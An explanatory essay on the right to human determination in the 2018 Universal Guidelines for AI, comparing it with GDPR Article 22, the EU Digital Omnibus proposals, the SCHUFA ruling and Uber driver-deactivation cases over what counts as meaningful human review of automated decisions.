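# The Right to Human Determination in the Universal Guidelines for AI

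## What does the right to human determination say, and how do its authors read it?

The right to human determination is the second of twelve principles in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (UGAI, 2018). It covers automated decisions about people, such as when a computer system refuses a loan, ranks a job applicant or scores a defendant, with or without a human taking part. The principle gives the person affected a right to have a human make the final decision.

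The Public Voice is a civil society coalition. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research centre focused on privacy and civil liberties, set it up in 1996 to involve the public in decisions about the future of the internet. By the coalition's own account, the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute first funded it, and EPIC supports it now. The coalition released the UGAI on 23 October 2018 at a symposium in Brussels, just before the annual meeting of the world's data protection commissioners. In its launch notice, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels*, EPIC counted more than 150 experts and 40 organisations as supporters, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

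Two of the UGAI's twelve principles are rights of individuals: transparency and human determination. Eight are obligations on the institutions that build and use AI systems, including fairness, data quality, cybersecurity and the duty to shut a system down. Of the remaining two, one prohibits secret profiling and the other prohibits national governments from giving their citizens general-purpose scores. The UGAI is not binding by itself. The Public Voice wanted governments to write it into national law and international agreements, and engineers to build it into their designs.

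### What the sentence leaves open

The full principle reads: "All individuals have the right to a final determination made by a person." The Public Voice does not define any of these words.

The Right to Transparency, one line above, applies to "an AI decision that concerns them", but Principle 2 has no such phrase and doesn't mention AI. The context narrows the principle's scope somewhat. The explanatory memorandum, a commentary that The Public Voice published the same month, limits the whole of the UGAI to systems that affect people's rights, and the UGAI's preamble mentions employment, housing, credit, commerce and criminal sentencing. But there is no threshold of seriousness, so the right applies equally to a refused mortgage and a blocked card payment, as long as each affects somebody's rights.

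The wording also leaves open when the person must decide. "Final" could mean last in time, so that a person must decide after the machine, or it could mean binding, so that the person's decision prevails whenever it is made. The wording fits both a prior human decision, made before the outcome takes effect, and later human review, in which a person reconsiders an automated decision that has already taken effect.

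The right also doesn't specify who the person should be, so it could be a clerk at the bank that refused the loan or a judge. Most of the other principles name the institution that owes the duty, but this one doesn't. It has no exceptions and sets no conditions on the person's authority or knowledge, both of which matter a good deal to whether their involvement is worth anything.

The Right to Human Determination stayed the same, word for word, between the draft that The Public Voice circulated for comment on 9 October 2018 and the final text. The principles on transparency and cybersecurity were also unchanged, but the other nine of the twelve principles changed in the two weeks before the launch. Several of the changes added qualifiers. The draft prohibited bias, while the final text prohibits "unfair bias". The draft also barred governments from keeping any score on their citizens, while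 the final text bars only a "general-purpose score". The drafters removed a requirement that decisions be replicable and a limit on secondary uses of data, and they added a duty to evaluate systems before deployment. Leaving the right unchanged is equally consistent with a deliberate choice to keep it absolute and with a plan to leave the detail to the memorandum.

### The memorandum's reading

The memorandum has four sentences on principle 2, and they form an argument.

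The Public Voice begins by saying that the right "reaffirms that individuals and not machines are responsible for automated decision-making". Responsibility is a slightly different subject from the principle's own, because a rule about who answers for a decision doesn't settle who makes it. A bank's directors, for example, can be responsible for a refusal that none of them ever saw. "Reaffirms" also implies an older rule, but The Public Voice cites none here. For the transparency principle, the memorandum names four sources in privacy law. One is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions. The GDPR is also in the general reference list, but nothing links it to principle 2. A week before the launch, CSISAC, the council that represents civil society at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had named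 an older source for the whole document. Its invitation to sign, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), gave the Madrid Privacy Declaration of 2009 as the main reference and described the aim as ensuring that "humans and not machines determine our future".

According to the memorandum, however, it is "in many instances" impossible or impractical to insert a human decision before the automated one. Its example of an autonomous vehicle is fair, because a car that has to brake in a fraction of a second can't wait for anyone's approval.

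The third sentence repeats that the aim is to ensure accountability. The fourth concludes that, "where an automated system fails", the principle should be understood as requiring "that a human assessment of the outcome be made".

The memorandum requires much less than the principle. The principle gives a right to all individuals, but the memorandum requires an assessment only when something has failed. The right is to a determination, which decides the matter, while an assessment might only describe what happened. It's also uncertain whether the affected person can demand the assessment. After a car crash, an accident investigator's report would seem to satisfy the memorandum, even if the injured passenger never asked for it and it did not change the passenger's position.

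Much then depends on the word "fails", which The Public Voice doesn't define. A system fails if it crashes, but it is unclear whether it also fails when it works as built but uses wrong data, when the data are right but the result is harsh, or when it is accurate on average but wrong about one person. Requiring human review only after a failure would also be circular, because someone usually has to look at a decision to discover that it was wrong, so unnoticed failures would never reach a person.

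This narrowing can be read in two ways. On the first reading, it limits the right everywhere, because the fourth sentence refers to "this principle", not to vehicles, and its opening "Thus" suggests a general conclusion about the principle. On the second, it limits the right only where a prior human decision is impracticable. The concession covers "many instances", which implies that there are others, and in those a person can decide first and the principle can apply as written. Assessment after a failure is then a fallback for cases such as cars, and a bank or a welfare office couldn't rely on it.

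The best outside evidence comes from EPIC, a separate organisation with very close ties to the authors. Three days after the launch, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) urged the US National Science Foundation to adopt the UGAI. The comments repeat the memorandum's conclusion about failure but leave out its vehicle example. Their examples are ordinary decisions, such as someone losing a job, credit or affordable health insurance because data brokers traded a wrong piece of information. EPIC concedes that nobody can review automated processes at every stage, and then applies the failure condition. This favours the view that the limit is general.

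A few pages later, the same comments suggest a broader reading. Writing about the workplace, EPIC describes the right as a final determination by a person "rather than an automated system" and as "a form of redress" for people affected by an automated decision, without requiring that the system has failed. Its example is the use of algorithms to assess schoolteachers, which critics had attacked for flawed statistics and narrowly chosen factors. If that counts as a system failing, then "fails" includes systems that run as designed but measure the wrong thing, and the condition is much less restrictive than it looks. EPIC doesn't say whether it counts. On balance, the confined view seems the better reading of the memorandum because it leaves the principle with a function, but EPIC doesn't consistently describe the right that way.

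### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's scoring system turns down a loan application because a data broker has attached a stranger's unpaid debt to the applicant's file.

If the right means a prior human decision, a loan officer sees the file and the score and decides before the bank answers. Every applicant gets this without asking. The officer can notice the stray debt only by looking past the score, and the bank has to pay for an officer's time on every application.

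If the right means human review on request after the decision, an automated loan refusal takes effect at once, and the applicant may lose the flat she meant to buy. But she can ask for an officer to reconsider without showing that anything went wrong, and the officer can grant the loan. The bank pays for review only in the cases that people contest. Applicants who don't know they can ask, or don't bother, are left with the automated decision.

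If the right means a human assessment only after a failure, the bank's refusal stands until someone establishes that the system failed. Counting a stranger's debt against her is a clear failure, but someone has to discover it first. The bank would then owe her an assessment of the outcome, but the memorandum doesn't say that it must decide again.

In a different case, the applicant's file is correct, and the system refuses her, as the bank designed it to, because she has been self-employed for only eight months. She has a signed two-year contract, but the online form had no box for it. An officer deciding beforehand could ask about her prospects, and one reviewing the refusal at her request could read the contract. Under the failure-only reading, nobody has to look at her case unless "fails" also covers a sound system that gives a poor answer. Applicants like her have the most to lose from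 the memorandum's wording, and they may well outnumber those refused over a stranger's debt.

The principle's wording is compatible with a prior decision by a person. Because a right that someone chooses not to use is still a right, the wording also fits review on request, though a little less well. It is hard to reconcile with the failure-only reading, under which a machine's determination can be final against the applicant's wishes.

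Two other principles are relevant to her case. She can hardly contest a refusal, let alone prove a failure, without knowing what the decision was based on, so in practice the right to human determination depends on the Right to Transparency, which covers the factors, logic and techniques behind a decision. The Termination Obligation applies to the whole system rather than one person's outcome. An institution must shut a system down once human control of it is no longer possible, whether or not anyone has complained.

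### Use after 2018

EPIC gave principle 2 a prominent place at first. Its news item on the National Science Foundation filing summarized the UGAI as a set of rights to "transparency and human determination" followed by various obligations (EPIC, 2018). When EPIC then took the UGAI to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, it based almost none of its argument on that principle.

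The first of these cases concerned HireVue, a company that scored video interviews for more than 700 employers. EPIC's *In re HireVue*, its page on the complaint it filed in November 2019, lists four UGAI principles that HireVue allegedly violated, which are transparency, fairness, assessment and accountability, and accuracy. The list doesn't include human determination. EPIC did quote the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which mention "capacity for human determination" as a safeguard, though the shared phrase doesn't establish that the OECD took it from the UGAI. *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), the complaint itself, also alleges that candidates could not meaningfully challenge their assessments, but EPIC put that allegation under the OECD principles too.

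EPIC gave no reason for leaving the right out. The right may have fitted the facts badly, because HireVue supplied scores and employers made the hiring decisions, so formally a person had already made the final determination.

That explanation doesn't apply to Airbnb. EPIC's *In re Airbnb* concerns a February 2020 complaint about secret "trustworthiness" scores for people booking accommodation, and the complaint relies on the same four principles. In August 2022 EPIC wrote to the FTC again, because Airbnb had announced software that could detect and block bookings likely to end in a party. Principle 2 seems made for such decisions, yet EPIC's *Supplemental Letter* mentions the right only in a footnote listing all twelve principles. EPIC asked the FTC to make Airbnb publish the system's factors and logic and submit to independent testing, but it didn't ask for a person to review blocked bookings.

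EPIC also petitioned the FTC in 2020 to write a general rule on commercial AI. Its *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce* lists the right to human determination among the twelve guidelines. EPIC then quoted five of the others as "key principles" and based its case on opacity, unfairness and lack of accountability.

In October 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington organisation, held a conference for the UGAI's fifth anniversary and reopened the text for signature. By mid-November it had endorsers from 41 countries. The Center's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) raises sustainability and gender equity as issues that had emerged since 2018. It reprints the memorandum's four sentences on human determination unchanged, including the example of the autonomous vehicle, and still does not define "fails".

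## Which earlier laws does the principle resemble, and how are they changing?

The right to human determination resembles several older rules in data protection law, though The Public Voice never named any of them as its source. In the explanatory memorandum, the coalition says that the UGAI combine elements of human rights doctrine, data protection law and ethical guidelines, and that some of the principles are new, but it doesn't identify which. Two of the laws it cites for the transparency principle, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and the GDPR, contain a rule on automated decisions, so the drafters very likely knew about it, though we can only guess whether they were adapting it.

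### From a French ban to a European right

The rule on automated decisions began in France, after a scandal over a government database called SAFARI. A news report revealed that the government wanted to link all its records on each citizen under a single identifier, and the discussions that followed led to the data protection law of January 1978. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces the rule from that law to the GDPR and reprints the successive texts.

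The French government's 1976 bill barred only courts and public authorities from assessing a person's behaviour on the sole basis of automated processing. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions, but limited it to processing that defines someone's profile or personality. It also made the rule stricter for courts by leaving out the word "sole", which it kept for administrative and private decisions. A welfare office could therefore consult a computer's profile of a claimant as long as something else also went into the decision, but a judge assessing a defendant's behaviour could not rely on one even as advice.

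The parliamentary report on the bill mentions "crime coefficients" in the United States as a development to avoid. Its author conceded that human decisions are fallible, but feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone has to interpret the law. This fear is the part of the rule's history closest to the memorandum, which also starts from the idea that people, not machines, are responsible. Djeffal observes that automated decisions were still a distant danger at the time, while the database was already a present one.

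In 1990 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, put the French formula into its proposal for a data protection directive. It kept nearly the same wording but changed the grammar in a way that still causes problems. French law had told decision-makers what they could not do, whereas the Commission's draft gave each person a right "not to be subject to" such a decision. The draft also left out courts and had no exceptions. The Commission explained that powerful institutions could shut people out of decisions by judging them on their "data shadow" alone. The European Parliament then proposed the first exceptions, including consent, and a right to challenge the information and arguments behind a harmful result.

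The Commission's second draft, in 1992, allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, but not for consent. The Commission warned that a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility, which resembles what is now called automation bias. The draft rule didn't address that danger very well, because it applied only to decisions based "solely" on automatic processing. It would cover a decision in which a person deferred to the machine only if deferring counted as not taking part.

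Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, the final version of 1995, obliged every member state to adopt a rule on decisions with legal or significant effects that rested solely on processing meant to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It was weaker than the 1992 draft in one respect, because the draft required that safeguards for contracts "must include" a chance for people to defend their point of view, while the Directive gives this only as an example. Article 15 also does not mention a human reviewer, so even if a refused borrower could put her case, the Directive did not specify that a person had to hear it.

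The human reviewer first appears in the Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR, which gives "the right to obtain human intervention" as an example of a safeguard for contracts. The European Parliament's 2014 text went much further. It said that profiling with legal or significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and had to include a human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached afterwards. The word "predominantly" would have covered the deferential official of 1992. The negotiations that produced the GDPR removed that word, the compulsory assessment and the explanation from the article. The Public Voice's memorandum also uses the phrase "human assessment", but the phrase is common enough that this may be a coincidence.

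Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty of 1981, had no rule on automated decisions. The modernised version of May 2018, which came five months before the UGAI, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This entitles people to a hearing but does not require a human to make the decision. The modernised version was not yet binding on any state when Djeffal wrote in 2020.

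Outside Europe, the older French model has lasted longer. Senegal's law of 2008 and Morocco's of 2009 reproduce the strict rule for courts. Both treat a contract decision as not solely automated if the person had an opportunity to comment, even if software alone made it. Uruguay's law of 2008 lets people challenge a decision based only on a profile of them and obtain the criteria and the program used to make it.

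### How Article 22 works

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a solely automated decision, whether or not it involves profiling, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

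Article 22 omits the Directive's requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects. Some commentators still apply the requirement, which would limit the article to profiling. Without it, as Djeffal argues, the article is a general rule on when an institution may automate decisions about people. Commentators also disagree about whether a decision in someone's favour can count as significant.

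Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions. A controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Paragraph 3 adds safeguards for the contract and consent exceptions. The person has "at least" the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Paragraph 3 doesn't apply when a law authorises the automation. That law must provide its own suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require them to include human intervention.

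Under paragraph 4, a decision that uses one of the exceptions may not be based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity, unless the person has explicitly consented or there is a substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are also required.

If the bank in the earlier loan example can use the contract exception, its automated refusal takes effect at once, and human intervention comes afterwards, as a review the applicant can request. "Intervention" is also less specific than "determination". Article 22 doesn't explicitly require the loan officer to decide the application afresh, although a right to contest a decision would be of little use if nobody could change it.

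Djeffal gives more weight to the words "at least", reading them to mean that the listed safeguards are only a minimum and that controllers must design each system around all the rights and interests it affects. The best additional protection then varies from case to case. For example, explaining how a tax authority detects fraud could help people evade detection, so independent oversight might protect taxpayers better.

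### A prohibition or a right to invoke?

Everyone agrees that Article 22 gives the individual a right, but not on whether it also binds controllers when nobody complains. If it applies only when people invoke it, a bank can automate all its refusals without qualifying for an exception and deal with objections as they arrive. If it is a prohibition, the bank must qualify for an exception before it switches the system on.

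The article's wording suggests a right that people must invoke. It has been phrased as a "right not to be subject to" since the 1990 draft, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, three Oxford researchers whom Djeffal cites, are open to reading it that way. The structure suggests a prohibition, because an exception for people who explicitly consent would be nearly pointless if the rule applied only to people who object. Djeffal adds a practical argument for a prohibition, which is that controllers face much less risk if enforcement depends on individuals, and some would break the rule in the hope that nobody noticed.

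The prohibition reading is now largely accepted. The EU's data protection authorities adopted it in their 2017 guidelines, and the Court of Justice of the EU did the same in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. A prohibition protects people who don't know that a machine decided about them, which matters for comparison with the UGAI.

| | UGAI principle 2 | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
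| Decisions covered | Not specified; the memorandum limits the UGAI to systems that affect people's rights | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Timing | Open: before or after the outcome takes effect | A person decides beforehand, unless an exception applies |
| Exceptions | None in the principle; the memorandum concedes that a prior human decision is often impractical | Contract, authorisation by law, explicit consent |
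| What the person can demand | A final determination made by a person | Under the contract and consent exceptions: human intervention, a chance to give their view, and to contest the decision |

Article 22 in effect combines two of the readings that the principle leaves open. It requires a prior human decision by default and substitutes later human review under the contract and consent exceptions. The memorandum is similar if its concession covers only cases where a prior human decision is impractical, but its fallback is weaker because Article 22 lets the borrower ask for human review without first showing that anything failed.

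### The United Kingdom reverses the default

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that copy with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. As Rijo summarises them, controllers may now automate significant decisions, subject to safeguards, unless special category data are involved. A British lender, for example, no longer needs to rely on one of the old exceptions to refuse an ordinary loan application automatically. For most decisions, then, UK law no longer requires by default that a human make the initial decision.

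### The EU's proposed rewrite

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, set out its changes alongside the Commission's wording in *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May.

The Commission would make two changes to Article 22. It would replace the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement that such a decision is allowed "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. It would also let a controller use the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The safeguards in paragraph 3 would stay.

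The first change has drawn the stronger criticism. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a move away from a general ban. Yet "allowed only where" and "forbidden unless" permit the same decisions. The new sentence would even settle the old dispute in favour of a rule that applies without anyone having to invoke it. But it would remove the language of a personal right, which may influence how courts read the rest of the text.

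The change to the contract exception seems more important. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) explains that, at present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a claim that automation was necessary. The Commission's stated aim is legal certainty, which is a reasonable concern. A human could make almost any decision that a bank's software makes, so under a strict test the exception would rarely apply. But the new test might exclude very little, since a lender always has to decide on an application somehow. Under the preamble, controllers should still choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but that comparison no longer includes a human alternative such as a loan officer.

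The Commission also says the whole package would simplify rules and improve competitiveness, and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, expects automated decisions to become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and human intervention to become a formality.

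Turki reports a 2026 study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec considered how four workplace cases, each of which had ended in enforcement or a successful claim, would have gone under the proposed amendments. One case concerned Uber drivers who lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec argue that the amendments would have strengthened Uber's position, because it could have called automated fraud detection necessary for its contracts with drivers even though a person could have made the decisions instead.

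In another case, about access to data, six Uber drivers had used the GDPR to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld drivers' claims in 2023. Under the amendments, an employer could object that a worker wanted the data for an employment dispute and not for data protection. This might hurt drivers more than the change to Article 22, since someone who can't find out how a decision was made will struggle to contest it.

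The study is a legal thought experiment by researchers at a trade union body, and no court has tested its conclusions. The researchers also chose cases that workers had won, so any change in outcome would be a loss for workers. The study still identifies a plausible mechanism by which a driver could keep the right to human intervention but lose the account, and the income, before any person looked at the case.

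### Where the proposal stands

The EU's data protection authorities issued their joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April by the member state chairing the talks, mentions that opinion as an influence on the compromise text as a whole. For Article 22, however, the note attributes the demand to keep "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" to "several delegations". EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had already moved in that direction.

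The Council's May text accordingly restores the "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, puts the three exceptions after the word "unless", and keeps the right to human intervention. But its preamble also keeps the Commission's point that, for contracts, a controller may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. The preamble of an EU law guides interpretation without creating obligations, so this is weaker than a change to the article. Still, the Council accepted most of the substance of the Commission's rejected sentence.

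The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, on 21 October 2026. Its treatment of Article 22 is probably close to the May wording, but it may have changed because the text went through further drafts in October. The late changes described by Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* concerned trade secrets and a report on the burden on small companies. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate.

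The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since had to work through more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects a position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Meanwhile, Article 22 still applies in the EU, as it has since May 2018.

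## When does a person's involvement count as a human decision?

A bank could satisfy the wording of the right to human determination by having a clerk confirm every score its system produces. The clerk would formally make the final determination but have no effect on the outcome. Neither the UGAI nor the explanatory memorandum provides a test to distinguish this clerk from a loan officer who considers each case. Data protection law needs such a test because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, and any controller could otherwise avoid the article by having someone confirm every automated decision.

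### The European regulators' test

The EU's data protection authorities set out a test in their 2017 guidelines on automated decisions (WP251, revised in February 2018). Human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, but not if a person reviews what is in effect the system's recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), applies the same test and stresses that the person must participate actively.

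These conditions exclude several kinds of review in name only. A call-centre worker who can only read out the refusal lacks authority. A new employee who doesn't know what the score measures lacks competence, and an officer who sees the score but not the file lacks the data. An officer who has all three but agrees with the system every time is harder to judge. Agreement alone proves little, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree nearly every time. WP251 doesn't set a minimum rate of disagreement, and one would be hard to defend.

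A similar standard applies to later human review, which people can request when a controller relies on the contract or consent exception. The reviewer must also assess any additional information the person provides, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. This would help the self-employed loan applicant who had nowhere on the form to enter a two-year contract. An officer who merely checked that the system had followed its own rules would not meet the standard. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues add in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* that a company can't use its contracts or terms of service to make people waive this review.

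### Finding the decision in a chain of steps

The test works only if it is clear which step is the decision. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, give the example of software that finds similar past cases for an official who is deciding on a welfare benefit. If only the last step counts, the official's involvement takes the whole chain outside Article 22, however much the software shaped the result. Davis and Schwemer call this the "locating decisions" problem, a phrase they borrow from Binns and Veale. They argue that recommendations and scores can be decisions too, partly because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". They acknowledge the objection that the word "solely" in Article 22 would then have almost no effect.

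The Court of Justice moved partly in the same direction six months later, in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a loan applicant whom a bank then turned down. It wouldn't disclose how it had weighted the data, and it maintained that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape Article 22, while the bank usually couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

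After *SCHUFA*, having a loan officer make the final decision isn't enough to make it a human one if the score has in practice determined the outcome. The court did not specify how strong the reliance on the score must be. In the case before it, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A lender that refuses six in ten applicants with low scores is harder to classify. Because the answer also depends on who uses the score, the same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as advice at another, and the credit agency may not know which.

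The ruling also complicates human review. If the agency made the decision, it must provide the human intervention. Its employee could remove a debt that belongs to someone else and recalculate the score, but the decision to grant the loan would rest with the bank's officer, who might not understand the score. Under WP251, a single reviewer should have both authority and competence, which here may be split between people at two companies.

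The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), accepted in October 2024 that public bodies may use software to select people as risks without a specific law, provided that they have first dealt with the risk of discrimination and that a person then meaningfully assesses the selected cases (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). In a letter of 8 August 2025, the AP added that significant consequences may follow only after that assessment, and that the selection must not automatically have others (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Flagging a tax return for inspection could meet these conditions, but if the flag also froze the taxpayer's refund, the software would already have made a decision. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has acknowledged the AP's concern that people did not always intervene meaningfully after a selection, or that the tax authority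 could not yet show that they did.

### What Uber failed to show in Amsterdam

Proof was also the main difficulty in the case of the four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that a specialised team investigated each signal and that it deactivated an account only if two employees agreed. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in March 2021 and, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, relied on it to find meaningful human intervention.

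On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process that Uber relied on. Software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts as well. The court objected that Uber hadn't explained how the team had influenced the decisions, and it saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

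WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another account of the judgment, reports that Uber had not shown that its Kraków team's work was much more than symbolic. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent. Turki reports that Uber also had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

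Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating the account, and the court thought this made genuine human intervention plausible enough. An interview is decent evidence that somebody paid attention to the case, but weak evidence that the interviewer could have kept the account open. The court seems to have accepted one visible sign of involvement without requiring proof of every element in WP251. Still, the judgment sensibly puts the burden on the company, because only the company can know what its reviewers did. It also gives companies a reason to record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it happens, as WP251 already recommends.

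Because of the interview, the court rejected the fourth driver's request for information about the logic of the decision. It held that the GDPR's right to this information covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this narrow reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that proves human involvement avoids both the prohibition on solely automated decisions and the duty to explain the algorithm. A driver who suspects that the reviewer simply followed the software therefore has less information to check that suspicion.

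### The 2026 Uber fine

The AP's own case against Uber began in 2020, when France's data protection authority, the CNIL, received a complaint from 171 French drivers through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The AP took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that, between 2018 and 2022, the company had made solely automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about those decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has since stopped the violations.

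The decision covers two kinds of deactivation. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and, according to the AP, permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while blocked. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in both kinds of deactivation.

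Uber disputes much of this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber said its policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation of any kind. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it's a poor measure of the whole case.

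The fine is the second largest under the GDPR so far. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates that it equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final decision.

The AP found no human involvement, so it didn't have to decide how much would have been enough. An appeal court might have to. If it accepts that people reviewed the permanent deactivations, it will need to examine what those people did, as the Amsterdam court did in 2023. The temporary suspensions raise a question of timing, because a driver who can contest a suspension has already lost income by the time anyone looks at it. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at the decisions first, which amounts to demanding that a person decide beforehand.

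### How much involvement is enough?

*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a March 2025 consultation document from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives guidance on the quality of human involvement. It is mainly about people who take part before a decision, though the AP considers its advice relevant to later human review too. The factors it discusses are not a checklist, and how much each one matters depends on the case.

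Its central idea is that reviewers should be able to use information that the algorithm can't. Software might treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see a misplaced comma. It might mark a warehouse worker as slow for clocking in late when the worker had been to the dentist. If reviewers can't consider such information, the AP warns, the decision may still count as solely automated. A loan officer who can only confirm that a self-employed applicant has been trading for eight months is therefore a doubtful safeguard, even with formal authority to approve the loan.

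The AP also considers less obvious pressures. Suppose an interviewer thinks that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but software has given the applicant a nine for leadership based on a cover letter. The interviewer may defer to the score because it looks more solid than an impression. In another example, a company that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. Even if the reviewers are competent and well informed, this instruction makes their review less meaningful. The AP concedes that human reviewers can be biased and that a request for more information can burden the person concerned.

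To check whether the arrangement works, the draft recommends counting how often reviewers depart from the algorithm's result, as a starting point for further investigation. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) also describes a recommendation to deliberately give reviewers misleading data or results to see whether they notice. This second method is more informative because approving a planted error shows that the reviewer missed it, while a reviewer who never overrules the system might be lazy or might be reviewing correct results.

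The AP published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists the guidance's main demands, including a manageable workload, appropriate timing, real authority to override the system, and monitoring of override rates. The guidance does not resolve the problem in *SCHUFA*. It leaves open when the outcome of a process is a "decision" and when a decision affects someone significantly, as the regulator states in its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

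In its response to the consultation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked for a stricter rule, under which the algorithm's role must be "supportive - not decisive or controlling". WP251 doesn't go that far, because a reviewer with real authority may still give a score a lot of weight. CAIDP's rule is closer to "solely or predominantly" in the European Parliament's 2014 text.

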